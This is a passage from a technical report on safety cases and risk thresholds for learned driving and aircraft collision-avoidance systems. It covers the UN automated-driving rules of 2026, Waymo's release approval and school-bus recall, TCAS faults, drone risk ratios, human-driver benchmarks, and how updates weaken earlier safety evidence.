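| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements on average but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the engineers should return to the third stage and revise their plans. This is a good result for the method, since the policy would have passed if the developers' tests had been the only check.

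A sceptical reviewer could also object that neither result shows whether the true success rate is above or below 60%. The team's 57.6%, from 250 tests near the obstacle, has a 95% interval of about 51% to 64%. The developers' 60.2%, from 1,000 tests, has an interval of about 57% to 63%.

The evidence for the second requirement also does not match the claim. The claim is that the vehicle will spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, but the evidence is an average over the test missions. If three missions spend 5 steps there and a fourth spends 48, the average is under 16 even though one mission in four breaks the limit. A safety case makes such mismatches easier to find because it puts each claim next to its evidence.

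The case study does not test the move from simulation to reality. The example vehicle exists only in the simulator, so the simulator represents it perfectly. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

### Cars that take instructions

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and written instructions and produce both driving commands and an explanation in words. A passenger can therefore ask the car to do something dangerous, a hazard that older planners didn't have.

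Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose two argument patterns for such models. Developers use one to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts suitable ones. They need both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but be useless.

Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator. They divided the claims among nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, overtaking and reversing, and considered what a safe and an unsafe instruction would lead to in each. The instruction "reverse", for example, is safe in an empty car park but dangerous with a child behind the car, so the developer needs evidence that the model distinguishes these situations. Because SimLingo's only sensor is a camera, the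 developer would also have to show that the camera covers the area behind the car.

The patterns are a useful checklist, and the nine situations give the argument a clear structure. But people can phrase an instruction in many ways, so this structure doesn't show that the tests cover what passengers will say.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a new version of its driver is ready. In September 2026 Waymo was still referring readers to this paper for its acceptance criteria.

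Waymo uses twelve criteria. Some concern the car's performance, such as how well it avoids collisions in set scenarios and how it does in simulated deployment. Others concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have dealt with every relevant bug. Engineers rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. If a risk remains above "very low" after they try to reduce it, someone has to review and approve it individually. Each criterion forms a branch of Waymo's safety case, in which the company argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the method for measuring it is credible.

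The owner of each method reports on the new release, a steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing a disappointing result.

Approval comes with conditions that limit the risk. The board can prohibit driving in dense fog, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where the driving conditions are less familiar.

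The board weighs Waymo's twelve results together instead of adding them up into one number. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Not using a single total is sensible, since a low crash rate in simulation shouldn't cancel out a serious unresolved bug. But it leaves a lot to the board's judgement, which outsiders can't check because the paper does not give the targets and, in one criterion, prints "X%" in place of the number.

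Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme over several months. According to EVMagz, the audit found the programme complied with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance. This is evidence that Waymo builds its safety cases properly, which is weaker than an independent judgement that a particular release is safe.

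Other developers may decide differently. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to argue that a system is ready. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, found no universal threshold for readiness. The companies combine requirements, measurements and benchmarks with engineering judgement.

### The UN rules of June 2026

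On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems and made the safety case central to them. The rules come in two documents with largely the same technical content, because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law.

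Manufacturers have several duties under the rules:

- They must run a safety management system for the whole life of the product and let auditors inspect it.
- They must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
- They must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that their simulators and other test environments are credible.
- They must monitor the cars in service and report significant safety events.

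The standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or another designated assessor reviews the safety case.

The rules contain few fixed pass marks. The drafters explained in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A fixed test would be easy to apply, but a developer could train a policy to pass it. With few such tests, the assessment depends heavily on how well the authority can judge an argument.

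Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that it would do so in "roughly one month".

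The United States, the United Kingdom and China voted for the global technical regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records. China said it was willing to implement it. The United States must start a process for adopting some or all of the regulation, but can decline to adopt it if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

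A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Japan has raised the concern that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause when a single learned model does everything from perception to decisions. It proposes to identify such problems first and then consider whether the rules need changing. Both subjects are on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague that begins on 7 December.

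### Can anyone trust the argument?

Critics object that the developer writes the safety case and already knows what conclusion it wants. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe and looked for evidence to confirm this. People assessing a learned planner that has driven millions of miles safely could easily make the same mistake.

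Waymo tries to reduce this bias by having a separate team write the case. Favaro and colleagues report that this team neither developed nor carried out the safety methods, and that another internal reviewer checks its work. This should help the company find defeaters, but all these people work for Waymo, so an outside authority with the power to refuse approval is a stronger safeguard.

Beuse and Lieu nevertheless opposed making safety cases compulsory because they feared that companies would write them to satisfy the regulator and stop using them to look for their own mistakes. That risk is real, and the Nimrod case shows that such paperwork can be worth little. But a voluntary system would depend most on the honesty of the companies with the most to hide, so the UN's choice to require safety cases seems better, provided that assessors can tell a good argument from a bad one.

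It is uncertain whether regulators can judge a full safety case. It may include thousands of pieces of evidence, and Beuse and Lieu acknowledge that regulators will need help to understand it. An assessor has to know enough about simulation, statistics and machine learning to find doubts that the case leaves out, as the reviewer did in the planner example. Mutual recognition makes a weak review more serious, because a mistake in one country could put the car on the roads of many others. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD*.

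Even a skilled assessor will struggle to say how confident to be in the whole case. Suppose that it has 20 steps, all of which must hold, and the engineers are 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every step holds is

$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82.$$

An 18% chance that something is wrong is high, but a failed step does not always make the car dangerous. The 99% is usually a guess, and a case can also fail because of a step nobody thought to include.

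Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate confidence in a safety case, including Bayesian networks and subjective logic. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An engineer with almost no test results can then express mostly uncertainty rather than choose a probability such as 50%. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies subjective logic to safety cases that change while the system is running. Subjective logic distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim, but someone still has to decide how much belief each piece of evidence deserves.

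Statistical bounds need less guesswork but cover less of the safety case. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates conservative limits on how often driving software misses something or raises a false alarm. It does not yet convert those limits into a risk for the whole car, which also depends on how often dangerous situations arise and how severe their consequences are.

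Simon Burton, who helped develop AMLAS-RL, proposed in a 2022 paper with Rueß that engineers reduce uncertainty step by step until confidence in the system reaches a tolerable level. Imrie and colleagues cite earlier work in which Burton and others stated each safety guarantee together with the assumptions it depends on. For the planner, the guarantee would be that the monitor stops 95% of dangerous paths, assuming the monitor knows where every object is. Engineers can test that assumption, watch for violations on the road and add a radar if there are too many. This gives them a practical way to improve the case, but the regulator still has to decide how much remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

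## How safe is safe enough, and compared with whom

In the learned planner example, a monitor with its own radar reduced the rate to about 1.2 injury crashes per million miles. That still exceeded the developer's claimed limit of one, though nobody had explained why the limit should be one. The benchmark for human drivers on the streets where Waymo drives is 3.77. That figure includes crashes from every cause, not just bad planning, but it suggests that a car could miss its developer's target and still be much safer than the drivers around it.

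Engineers and regulators use several yardsticks for acceptable risk, and a policy can pass one and fail another.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

American and European rules for airliners require a catastrophic failure condition, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as no more than about once per billion flight hours.

They derived the number from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

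$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\text{ per flight hour}.$$

The strictest target in either domain therefore started as a promise to be no worse than existing aircraft.

The target applies to each failure condition separately. At the current 75 million jet flight hours a year, a single condition exactly at the limit would occur about once in 13 years. A hundred such conditions would together cause seven or eight failures a year.

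The target also covers only equipment failures. If ACAS Xa follows its table correctly and two aircraft still pass too close, the equipment has not failed in this sense, so meeting the target alone doesn't show that a learned policy is safe.

### Counting the collisions a system causes

A risk ratio accounts for a collision avoidance system's bad choices, because near mid-air collisions that the system causes raise the ratio and those it prevents lower it. Any ratio below 1 means the system reduces risk overall.

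A risk ratio gives every near mid-air collision the same weight. Suppose that 1,000 would happen without any system. Design A fails to prevent 30 of them and causes 10 new ones, while design B fails to prevent 45 and causes none. A has the lower risk ratio, at 4% against 4.5%. But if a near mid-air collision that the system causes counts twice as much as one it fails to prevent, A's weighted ratio rises to 5% and B is better. Simulation can supply these counts, but someone has to choose the weight.

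The ratio also doesn't show how low is low enough. For airliners, the practical standard has been the present system, TCAS II. According to the *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Manual* from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, ACAS X is expected to reduce nuisance alerts "while maintaining existing levels of safety". EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* goes further and presents ACAS Xa as a way to increase safety.

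EUROCONTROL's overall results meet both aims. But ACAS Xa does slightly worse than TCAS II in vertical chases, so it would fail a rule that it must be no worse in any kind of encounter. Such a rule would have kept TCAS II in service and given up ACAS Xa's larger gain in encounters where one pilot disobeys. The average is the better measure here because the same airline passengers are exposed to both kinds of encounter.

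### Drones and aircraft that do not cooperate

A drone has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system. One way to set a standard for this system is to work backwards from how safe the airspace should be. *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, an appendix to a NASA study, lists the quantities involved, which give

$$R_{\text{required}}=\frac{\text{acceptable collisions per hour}}{\text{encounters per hour}\times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{encounter})},$$

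where the probability in the denominator is for a drone that does nothing to avoid the other aircraft.

Suppose a hypothetical drone has one encounter every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 encounters would end in a collision without a collision avoidance system, which is one collision per million hours. If regulators accept one per 5 million hours, the system needs a risk ratio of 20% or less. If traffic doubles the encounter rate, it needs 10% or less, so a system that was safe enough can become inadequate without any change to its software.

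To estimate encounter rates, the NASA researchers replayed radar tracks of light aircraft from 21 days in 2012 alongside about 20,000 simulated drone flights. Most of the radars could not measure the height of aircraft without a transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude. The researchers gave each of these aircraft a single cruising altitude drawn from a statistical distribution, which left out encounters during climbs and descents. The encounter rate is therefore least certain for aircraft without transponders, which are also the hardest for a drone to detect.

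The required ratio also depends on whether the other aircraft cooperates by transmitting its position. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) covers smaller drones that meet crewed aircraft in lower-risk airspace, typically below about 1,200 feet. The 2020 edition allowed a risk ratio of up to 0.18 for cooperative aircraft and 0.30 for the rest. At those limits, the remaining share of the original risk would be two-thirds higher for the pilot of a glider that transmits nothing than for the pilot of a cooperative aircraft. The looser limit makes technical sense because the drone has to find the glider with radar or a camera, but a collision would be no less serious for the glider's pilot.

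ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* proposes to refine these limits using new research, including ASSURE's 2024 university study for the FAA, *Risk Ratio Validation*, and work on how well human pilots see other aircraft. If pilots miss more aircraft than the standard's writers assumed, a drone could match them with a less capable detect-and-avoid system.

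Larger drones come under a different standard, written by RTCA. During its development, committee members complained that it had no top-level performance requirement from which to derive the detailed ones. To support the FAA's safety assessment, Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, later simulated equipment that only just met the standard. This was a sensible precaution, because averaging in results from better equipment could hide a weak requirement.

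The definition of a near miss for drones is not settled. The usual volume, 500 feet by 100 feet, is based on the size of crewed aircraft, and Katz and colleagues report proposals for a smaller volume around small drones. Risk ratios are comparable only if they use the same volume.

### The competent and careful driver

Under the UN rules for automated driving, a system must not create unreasonable risks and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

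This is a higher standard than the average driver. Suppose that drunk, distracted and reckless drivers cover 5% of all miles but account for 40% of deaths. If the overall rate is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for everyone else is

$$1.10\times\frac{0.60}{0.95}\approx 0.69.$$

A car with a rate of 0.9 would then be 18% safer than the average driver and 30% more dangerous than a careful one.

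Manufacturers have some freedom in how they make the comparison. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle standards forum, describes two approaches. In a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer compares its car with a model of a human driver or with data from a suitable group of drivers. In a behaviour-based approach, it works out how a competent and careful driver would behave and shows that the car behaves that way. The guidance does not rank one above the other. Manufacturers can combine them, but should explain their choice and take national differences into account. The guidance is not final and could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

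Whether an automated car passes an assessment can depend on when the comparison with a reference driver starts. Suppose the car is driving past a parked van at 30 mph when a child steps out 15 metres ahead. A reference driver who takes a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 26 metres to stop from that speed. If the comparison starts when the child appears, the collision was unavoidable and does not count against the car. A behaviour-based assessment could also consider the approach. If a careful driver would have slowed to 20 mph beside the van, that driver would have stopped in just under 15 metres, so the car fails.

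A reference-driver model can avoid this problem if it also chooses the approach speed, but then its designers have to decide how cautious it should be. An earlier UN regulation, No. 157, on automated lane keeping on motorways, shows how much such details matter. It provides two driver models. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, regulators use them to separate the accidents an automated system should prevent from those it need not.

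Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested two human benchmark models on real near-crashes where another car had cut in. One model braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases where the drivers had not. The other generally braked much earlier than the drivers. Whether an automated car looks competent or dangerous could therefore depend on which model it is compared with.

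A behaviour-based approach avoids relying on a single simulated driver, but a car can slow beside parked vans, keep its distance and give way correctly, and still crash too often in situations that nobody listed. Combining the approaches is probably best. The approval authority should also agree the method with the manufacturer before testing begins, because a manufacturer that chooses afterwards can pick a comparison that its car passes.

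### Road and air rates on one scale

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the American road rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.26 in 2023. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, this is

$$\frac{1.10}{10^8}\times 30=3.3\times10^{-7}\text{ deaths per vehicle-hour},$$

or 3.3 deaths per 10 million vehicle-hours. For American general aviation, which is mostly light aircraft, Katz and colleagues give a rate of about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, compared with one per 650 million for jets.

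| Rate or limit | What it counts | Number per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| US road travel, 2025 | Deaths | 330 |
| US general aviation | Mid-air collisions | 250 |
| EU guide figure for fully automated vehicles | Deaths | 100 |
| Jet transports worldwide | Mid-air collisions | 1.5 |
| Airliner certification target | Occurrences of one catastrophic failure condition | 1 |

The table doesn't rank the risks, because the units differ. The road figure is over 200 times the jet figure, but it counts deaths from every kind of crash, while the jet figure counts collisions of one kind. If each jet collision killed 100 people, there would be about 150 deaths per billion flight hours, nearly half the road figure. But if each jet carried 100 people and each car 1.5, the rates would be about 1.5 deaths per billion person-hours for jets and 220 for cars, although the road deaths include pedestrians.

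The table shows that applying aviation's number to cars, as a limit of one death per billion hours, would require car travel to be 330 times safer than it is now. To demonstrate this under the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive for 3 billion hours, or 90 billion miles at 30 mph, without a death. Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 9 million hours at that speed.

European Union rules adopted in 2022 give a less demanding figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This figure is only a guide, and manufacturers can use other measures if they can justify them.

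Any comparison with human drivers also depends on the place and the year. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A car with a rate of 1.0 everywhere would be much safer than the average driver in New Mexico but much more dangerous than the average driver in Rhode Island. A car with a rate of 1.17 would have been 15% safer than average in 2021, when the national rate was 1.38, but worse than average by 2025. A regulator that wants automated cars to stay safer than human drivers has to keep updating the death rate it allows.

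### The cost of waiting

Supporters of a net reduction in harm argue that a stricter standard can lead to more deaths, because it delays cars that are already safer than the drivers they replace. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case in a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, which compared releasing automated cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios.

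An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If automated cars drove a tenth of the miles and had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would prevent about 730 deaths a year. Waiting five years for a better car would therefore mean over 3,600 preventable deaths. Supporters of early deployment can also point out that newly licensed teenagers are not held to a one-in-a-billion limit.

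This argument assumes that early release does not delay better cars. Suppose a version 80% safer than human drivers would prevent about 2,900 deaths a year over the same mileage. If a scandal involving the early cars kept all automated cars off the road for the first two years this version could have been used, about 5,900 people would die whom it could have saved. That would cancel eight years of gains from the early cars. The argument for early release is therefore strongest when the improvement is large and outsiders can check it. Waymo's reduction of about 80% in injury crashes is a much better basis for it than a 10% improvement in simulation.

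### Who bears the harm

Critics of judging safety by the average argue that fewer deaths in total can still mean more deaths in some groups. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths, 80 among car occupants and 20 among pedestrians. Automated cars reduce occupant deaths to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths to 30. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. The occupants chose to use the car and benefit from its safety, while the pedestrians never agreed to the extra risk.

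An average can also hide new kinds of harm, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian or an ACAS Xu prototype turned an aircraft back into an intruder's path. Novelty alone is a weak reason to give a death more weight, as some people do, because the victim is no better off if the mistake is familiar. But it is a good reason to investigate, because every car runs the same software and the mistake could happen again elsewhere.

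Safety engineers partly answer this question by combining a fixed limit on risk with a duty to reduce risk further wherever the cost is reasonable. British practice calls this "as low as reasonably practicable". Both are needed, because a network that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build and still be too dangerous to drive a car, while a car that meets its limit might have a fault that its maker could fix in an afternoon. For driving, it would be sensible to require a net reduction in harm and also limit the risk to each group of road users, so that benefits to passengers can't offset harm to pedestrians.

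### What evidence can settle

More fleet data would resolve some of this dispute by showing whether pedestrians and cyclists are worse off, but collecting enough would take a long time. Pedestrians account for a little under a fifth of American road deaths, or about 0.2 per 100 million miles. By the $3/p$ rule, a fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that it was no worse for pedestrians than human drivers are. That is more than five times the distance needed for deaths of all kinds.

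Regulators could track near misses and measurements such as following distance long before a fleet has enough deaths to estimate a fatality rate. A European Commission study listed alongside UNECE's *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) tested how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving, using recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Someone still has to check that these measurements also work for automated cars, because an automated car might keep a perfect distance from every vehicle it detects and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

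Researchers can also test driver models against real drivers, measure how often drones meet aircraft without transponders, and find out whether early deployment speeds up improvement or provokes a backlash. Any of these results could change which policy a regulator should approve.

Some safety questions are value judgements that no data can settle: how many passengers' lives would justify one extra pedestrian death, whether a collision that a system causes is worse than one it fails to prevent, and whether a machine should have to match the average driver or a careful one. Katz and colleagues mention preference elicitation, a way to infer what balance people want between safety and other goals, such as fewer alerts. For ACAS X, they list the stakeholders as the FAA, a European air traffic research programme, equipment makers and pilots' associations. A similar exercise for cars would also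 have to include pedestrians and cyclists, who share the road with the car but have no say in whether to buy or ride in it.

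## Whether evidence survives updates and new conditions

Evidence that a policy meets an agreed safety limit comes from one version of the software, used in particular places and traffic. Aircraft collision avoidance systems change slowly because engineers simulate a proposed change, write it into an international standard and then wait years for airlines to install it. A driverless fleet can get new software within weeks, so developers can fix its faults quickly, but much of its safety record comes from versions it no longer runs.

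### The slow correction of TCAS

TCAS II version 7.0 had two serious faults, both in features meant to improve on the previous version. Pilots had sometimes misunderstood "Reduce climb, reduce climb" as an order to climb, so version 7.0 replaced it with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Version 7.0 could also reverse an advisory, for example from climb to descend, if the other pilot did not cooperate. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) describes the faults.

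TCAS II version 7.0 could not reverse an advisory while both aircraft were at the same height and climbing or descending together, which is when a reversal is most needed. Simulations revealed this in 2000. In the Überlingen collision two years later, the crew of a Tupolev 154 obeyed the controller and descended from 36,000 feet, while a Boeing 757 at the same height followed its own advisory to descend. Neither system reversed its advisory. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

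The new phrase also failed. Several European airlines found that pilots did the opposite of the first "adjust" advisory in almost 5% of cases. In 2003 an Airbus over France was climbing at 3,300 feet per minute when TCAS advised its crew to reduce the climb rate to 1,000. They increased it to more than 6,000 and passed another Airbus with 300 feet of vertical separation.

To estimate the danger, analysts multiplied how often each fault occurred by the chance that it would end in a collision. One airline's records contained two failed reversals in 422,661 flight hours, or 4.7 per million hours. The chance of a collision came from how close the aircraft passed in known cases. By 2010 the average separation in these cases was 150 feet vertically and 0.9 nautical miles (about 5,470 feet) horizontally. Analysts compared this with the near mid-air collision volume and assumed that one near mid-air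 collision in ten is an actual collision. With the average separations, this gives roughly

$$\frac{100}{150}\times\frac{500}{5470}\times 0.1\approx 0.006.$$

The earlier estimate used 0.0047, which gave 2.2 collisions per 100 million flight hours from failed reversals. Wrong-way responses added 0.5, for a total of 2.7. That rate is equivalent to one collision in Europe every three years, and is 27 times the limit for catastrophic equipment failures.

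In 2010 EUROCONTROL added 3.4 million flight hours of British and French data from 2009. Its estimate of the collision rate fell to about one per 100 million hours, or one every 7.5 years, although the software had not changed. EUROCONTROL suggests that pilots had become more aware of the problem and that analysts were searching less thoroughly for new cases. Chance may also explain part of the fall, since the original rate of failed reversals was based on only two events. Evidence about an unchanged policy can therefore go out of date when the people who use or monitor the policy start to behave differently.

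Version 7.1 corrected both faults. It detects when an aircraft is not following its advisory, allows the advisory to be reversed earlier, and replaces the confusing phrase. European rules required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015, almost 16 years after the simulations. If no aircraft had upgraded between the 2010 study and the December 2015 deadline, the chance of at least one collision in Europe would have been about 50%.

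### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while children could still be crossing.

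Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and identified the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had been corrected by 17 November. Waymo filed the recall in December, when the faulty software was no longer in use. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The crash record could not have revealed this fault. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week, so the cars drove roughly 17 million miles between the wide deployment and the last of the 12 citations. The citation rate was therefore about 0.7 per million miles, similar to Waymo's rate of injury crashes. But if one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, 12 passes would cause an average of only 0.012 such crashes, so Waymo's overall record could be excellent even while its cars repeated a dangerous mistake.

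The violations continued after the correction. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, five of which came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

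On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo had already corrected one cause of such violations, but this one involved the remote staff, so testing the driving software alone would have missed it.

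In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The correction may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If there were 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the next ten, for example, most would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. Outsiders do not know the real rates because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

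### Why an update can cause a fault elsewhere

Waymo's fault arose from an interaction between a prediction method and an older feature. Retraining a single network can cause similar surprises, because the network uses the same weights in every situation.

Suppose that a very simple policy brakes with strength $wx$, where $x$ describes the situation and $w$ is its only weight. Engineers want stronger braking at $x=1$, so training raises $w$ from 0.5 to 0.7. Braking at $x=3$ then rises from 1.5 to 2.1, although nobody wanted a change there. In a large network, a small training step on situation $x$ changes the output $f$ in another situation $x'$ by approximately

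$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla \ell(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell$ is the training error, and $\nabla$ measures how a quantity changes with each weight. The effect disappears only if the two gradients are perpendicular. Two scenes can look unrelated to an engineer and still depend on many of the same weights.

Re-optimising the ACAS X table after changing a cost can also alter advisories in many states. Engineers can compare the old and new tables and list every grid state where the preferred advisory changed, but nobody can make such a list for a network that takes camera images.

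Driving developers instead use a regression suite, a collection of scenarios that they rerun on every new version. The overall pass rate can stay the same even when an update introduces new failures. For example, if the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios, the new one might fix 60 of those but fail 60 others. Engineers therefore need to examine each new failure. The suite also has to run in closed loop, because updates that drive worse can pass an open-loop check, as in the ContinualDrive study.

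A staged release can expose situations missing from the suite while only some cars run the new version. Under the zero-failure rule, cars must drive about 4.3 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that occurs 0.7 times per million miles. At two million miles a week, Waymo's whole fleet would take about two weeks to drive that far, but a tenth of the fleet would take five months. Waymo installed its school-bus correction in stages over 12 days, which is long enough to find common faults but probably not one this rare.

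If a fault appears before a correction is ready, the developer can restrict where the cars drive. Because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving while engineers investigated failures around construction zones, according to its June 2026 recall report. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

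### Discounting the old record

Bayesian methods can give the old version's record less weight instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. If the old version had $k_0$ crashes in $n_0$ miles and the new one has $k$ crashes in $n$ miles, a simple estimate of the new crash rate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{ak_0+k}{an_0+n},$$

where $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the old version had 67 crashes in 100 million miles and the new one has 10 in 10 million. Full weight gives 0.70 crashes per million miles, a weight of 0.1 gives 0.84, and ignoring the old record gives 1.00. The choice of weight could decide whether the new version meets its target.

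Another method uses the new data to determine how much the old record counts. Suppose the old rate was one crash per million miles, and engineers think there is a 10% chance that an update has tripled it. That probability falls to 0.2% after two million miles without a crash, but six crashes in the same distance would raise it to 60%, and the old record would lose most of its value.

A long record for the old version cannot remove doubt about the update. If engineers are 95% sure that the old version meets the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, they can guarantee only 85% confidence in the new version, because the 5% and 10% doubts may add up. Even perfect knowledge of the old version would raise this to only 90%, so higher confidence requires evidence about the new version.

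Discounting all earlier evidence about a policy by the same amount is also too crude. A new prediction method probably has little bearing on whether the brakes work in the rain, but it weakens the evidence about every decision that depends on prediction. It makes more sense to discount the evidence for each hazard separately, although shared weights make it hard to know which behaviours an update has left unchanged.

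When the policy stays the same but the place changes, engineers can sometimes adjust the old crash rate for the new mix of conditions. Suppose a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles in dry weather and 2 in rain. Its overall rate is 0.65 in a city where 10% of its miles are wet, and should be 1.1 in one where 40% are. This works only if driving in the rain is equally dangerous in both cities. If the first city has no trams, its record can't be used to estimate the crash rate around them.

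### A guarantee for new tasks

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how well an unchanged policy will do on tasks it has not encountered. A task here is a complete environment, such as a junction with its own layout and traffic. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks and run the policy many times on each.
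2. Calculate a lower limit on the policy's true success rate for each task, with a small chance that the limit is too high.
3. Choose a required success rate and count the tasks whose lower limits fall short of it.
4. Use this count to limit the share of all tasks on which the policy would fall short, allowing for some of the lower limits being wrong.

Suppose that engineers require a 99% success rate, test 200 tasks 1,000 times each, and see no failures. If each lower limit has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, it is

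$$0.0001^{1/1000}\approx 0.991,$$

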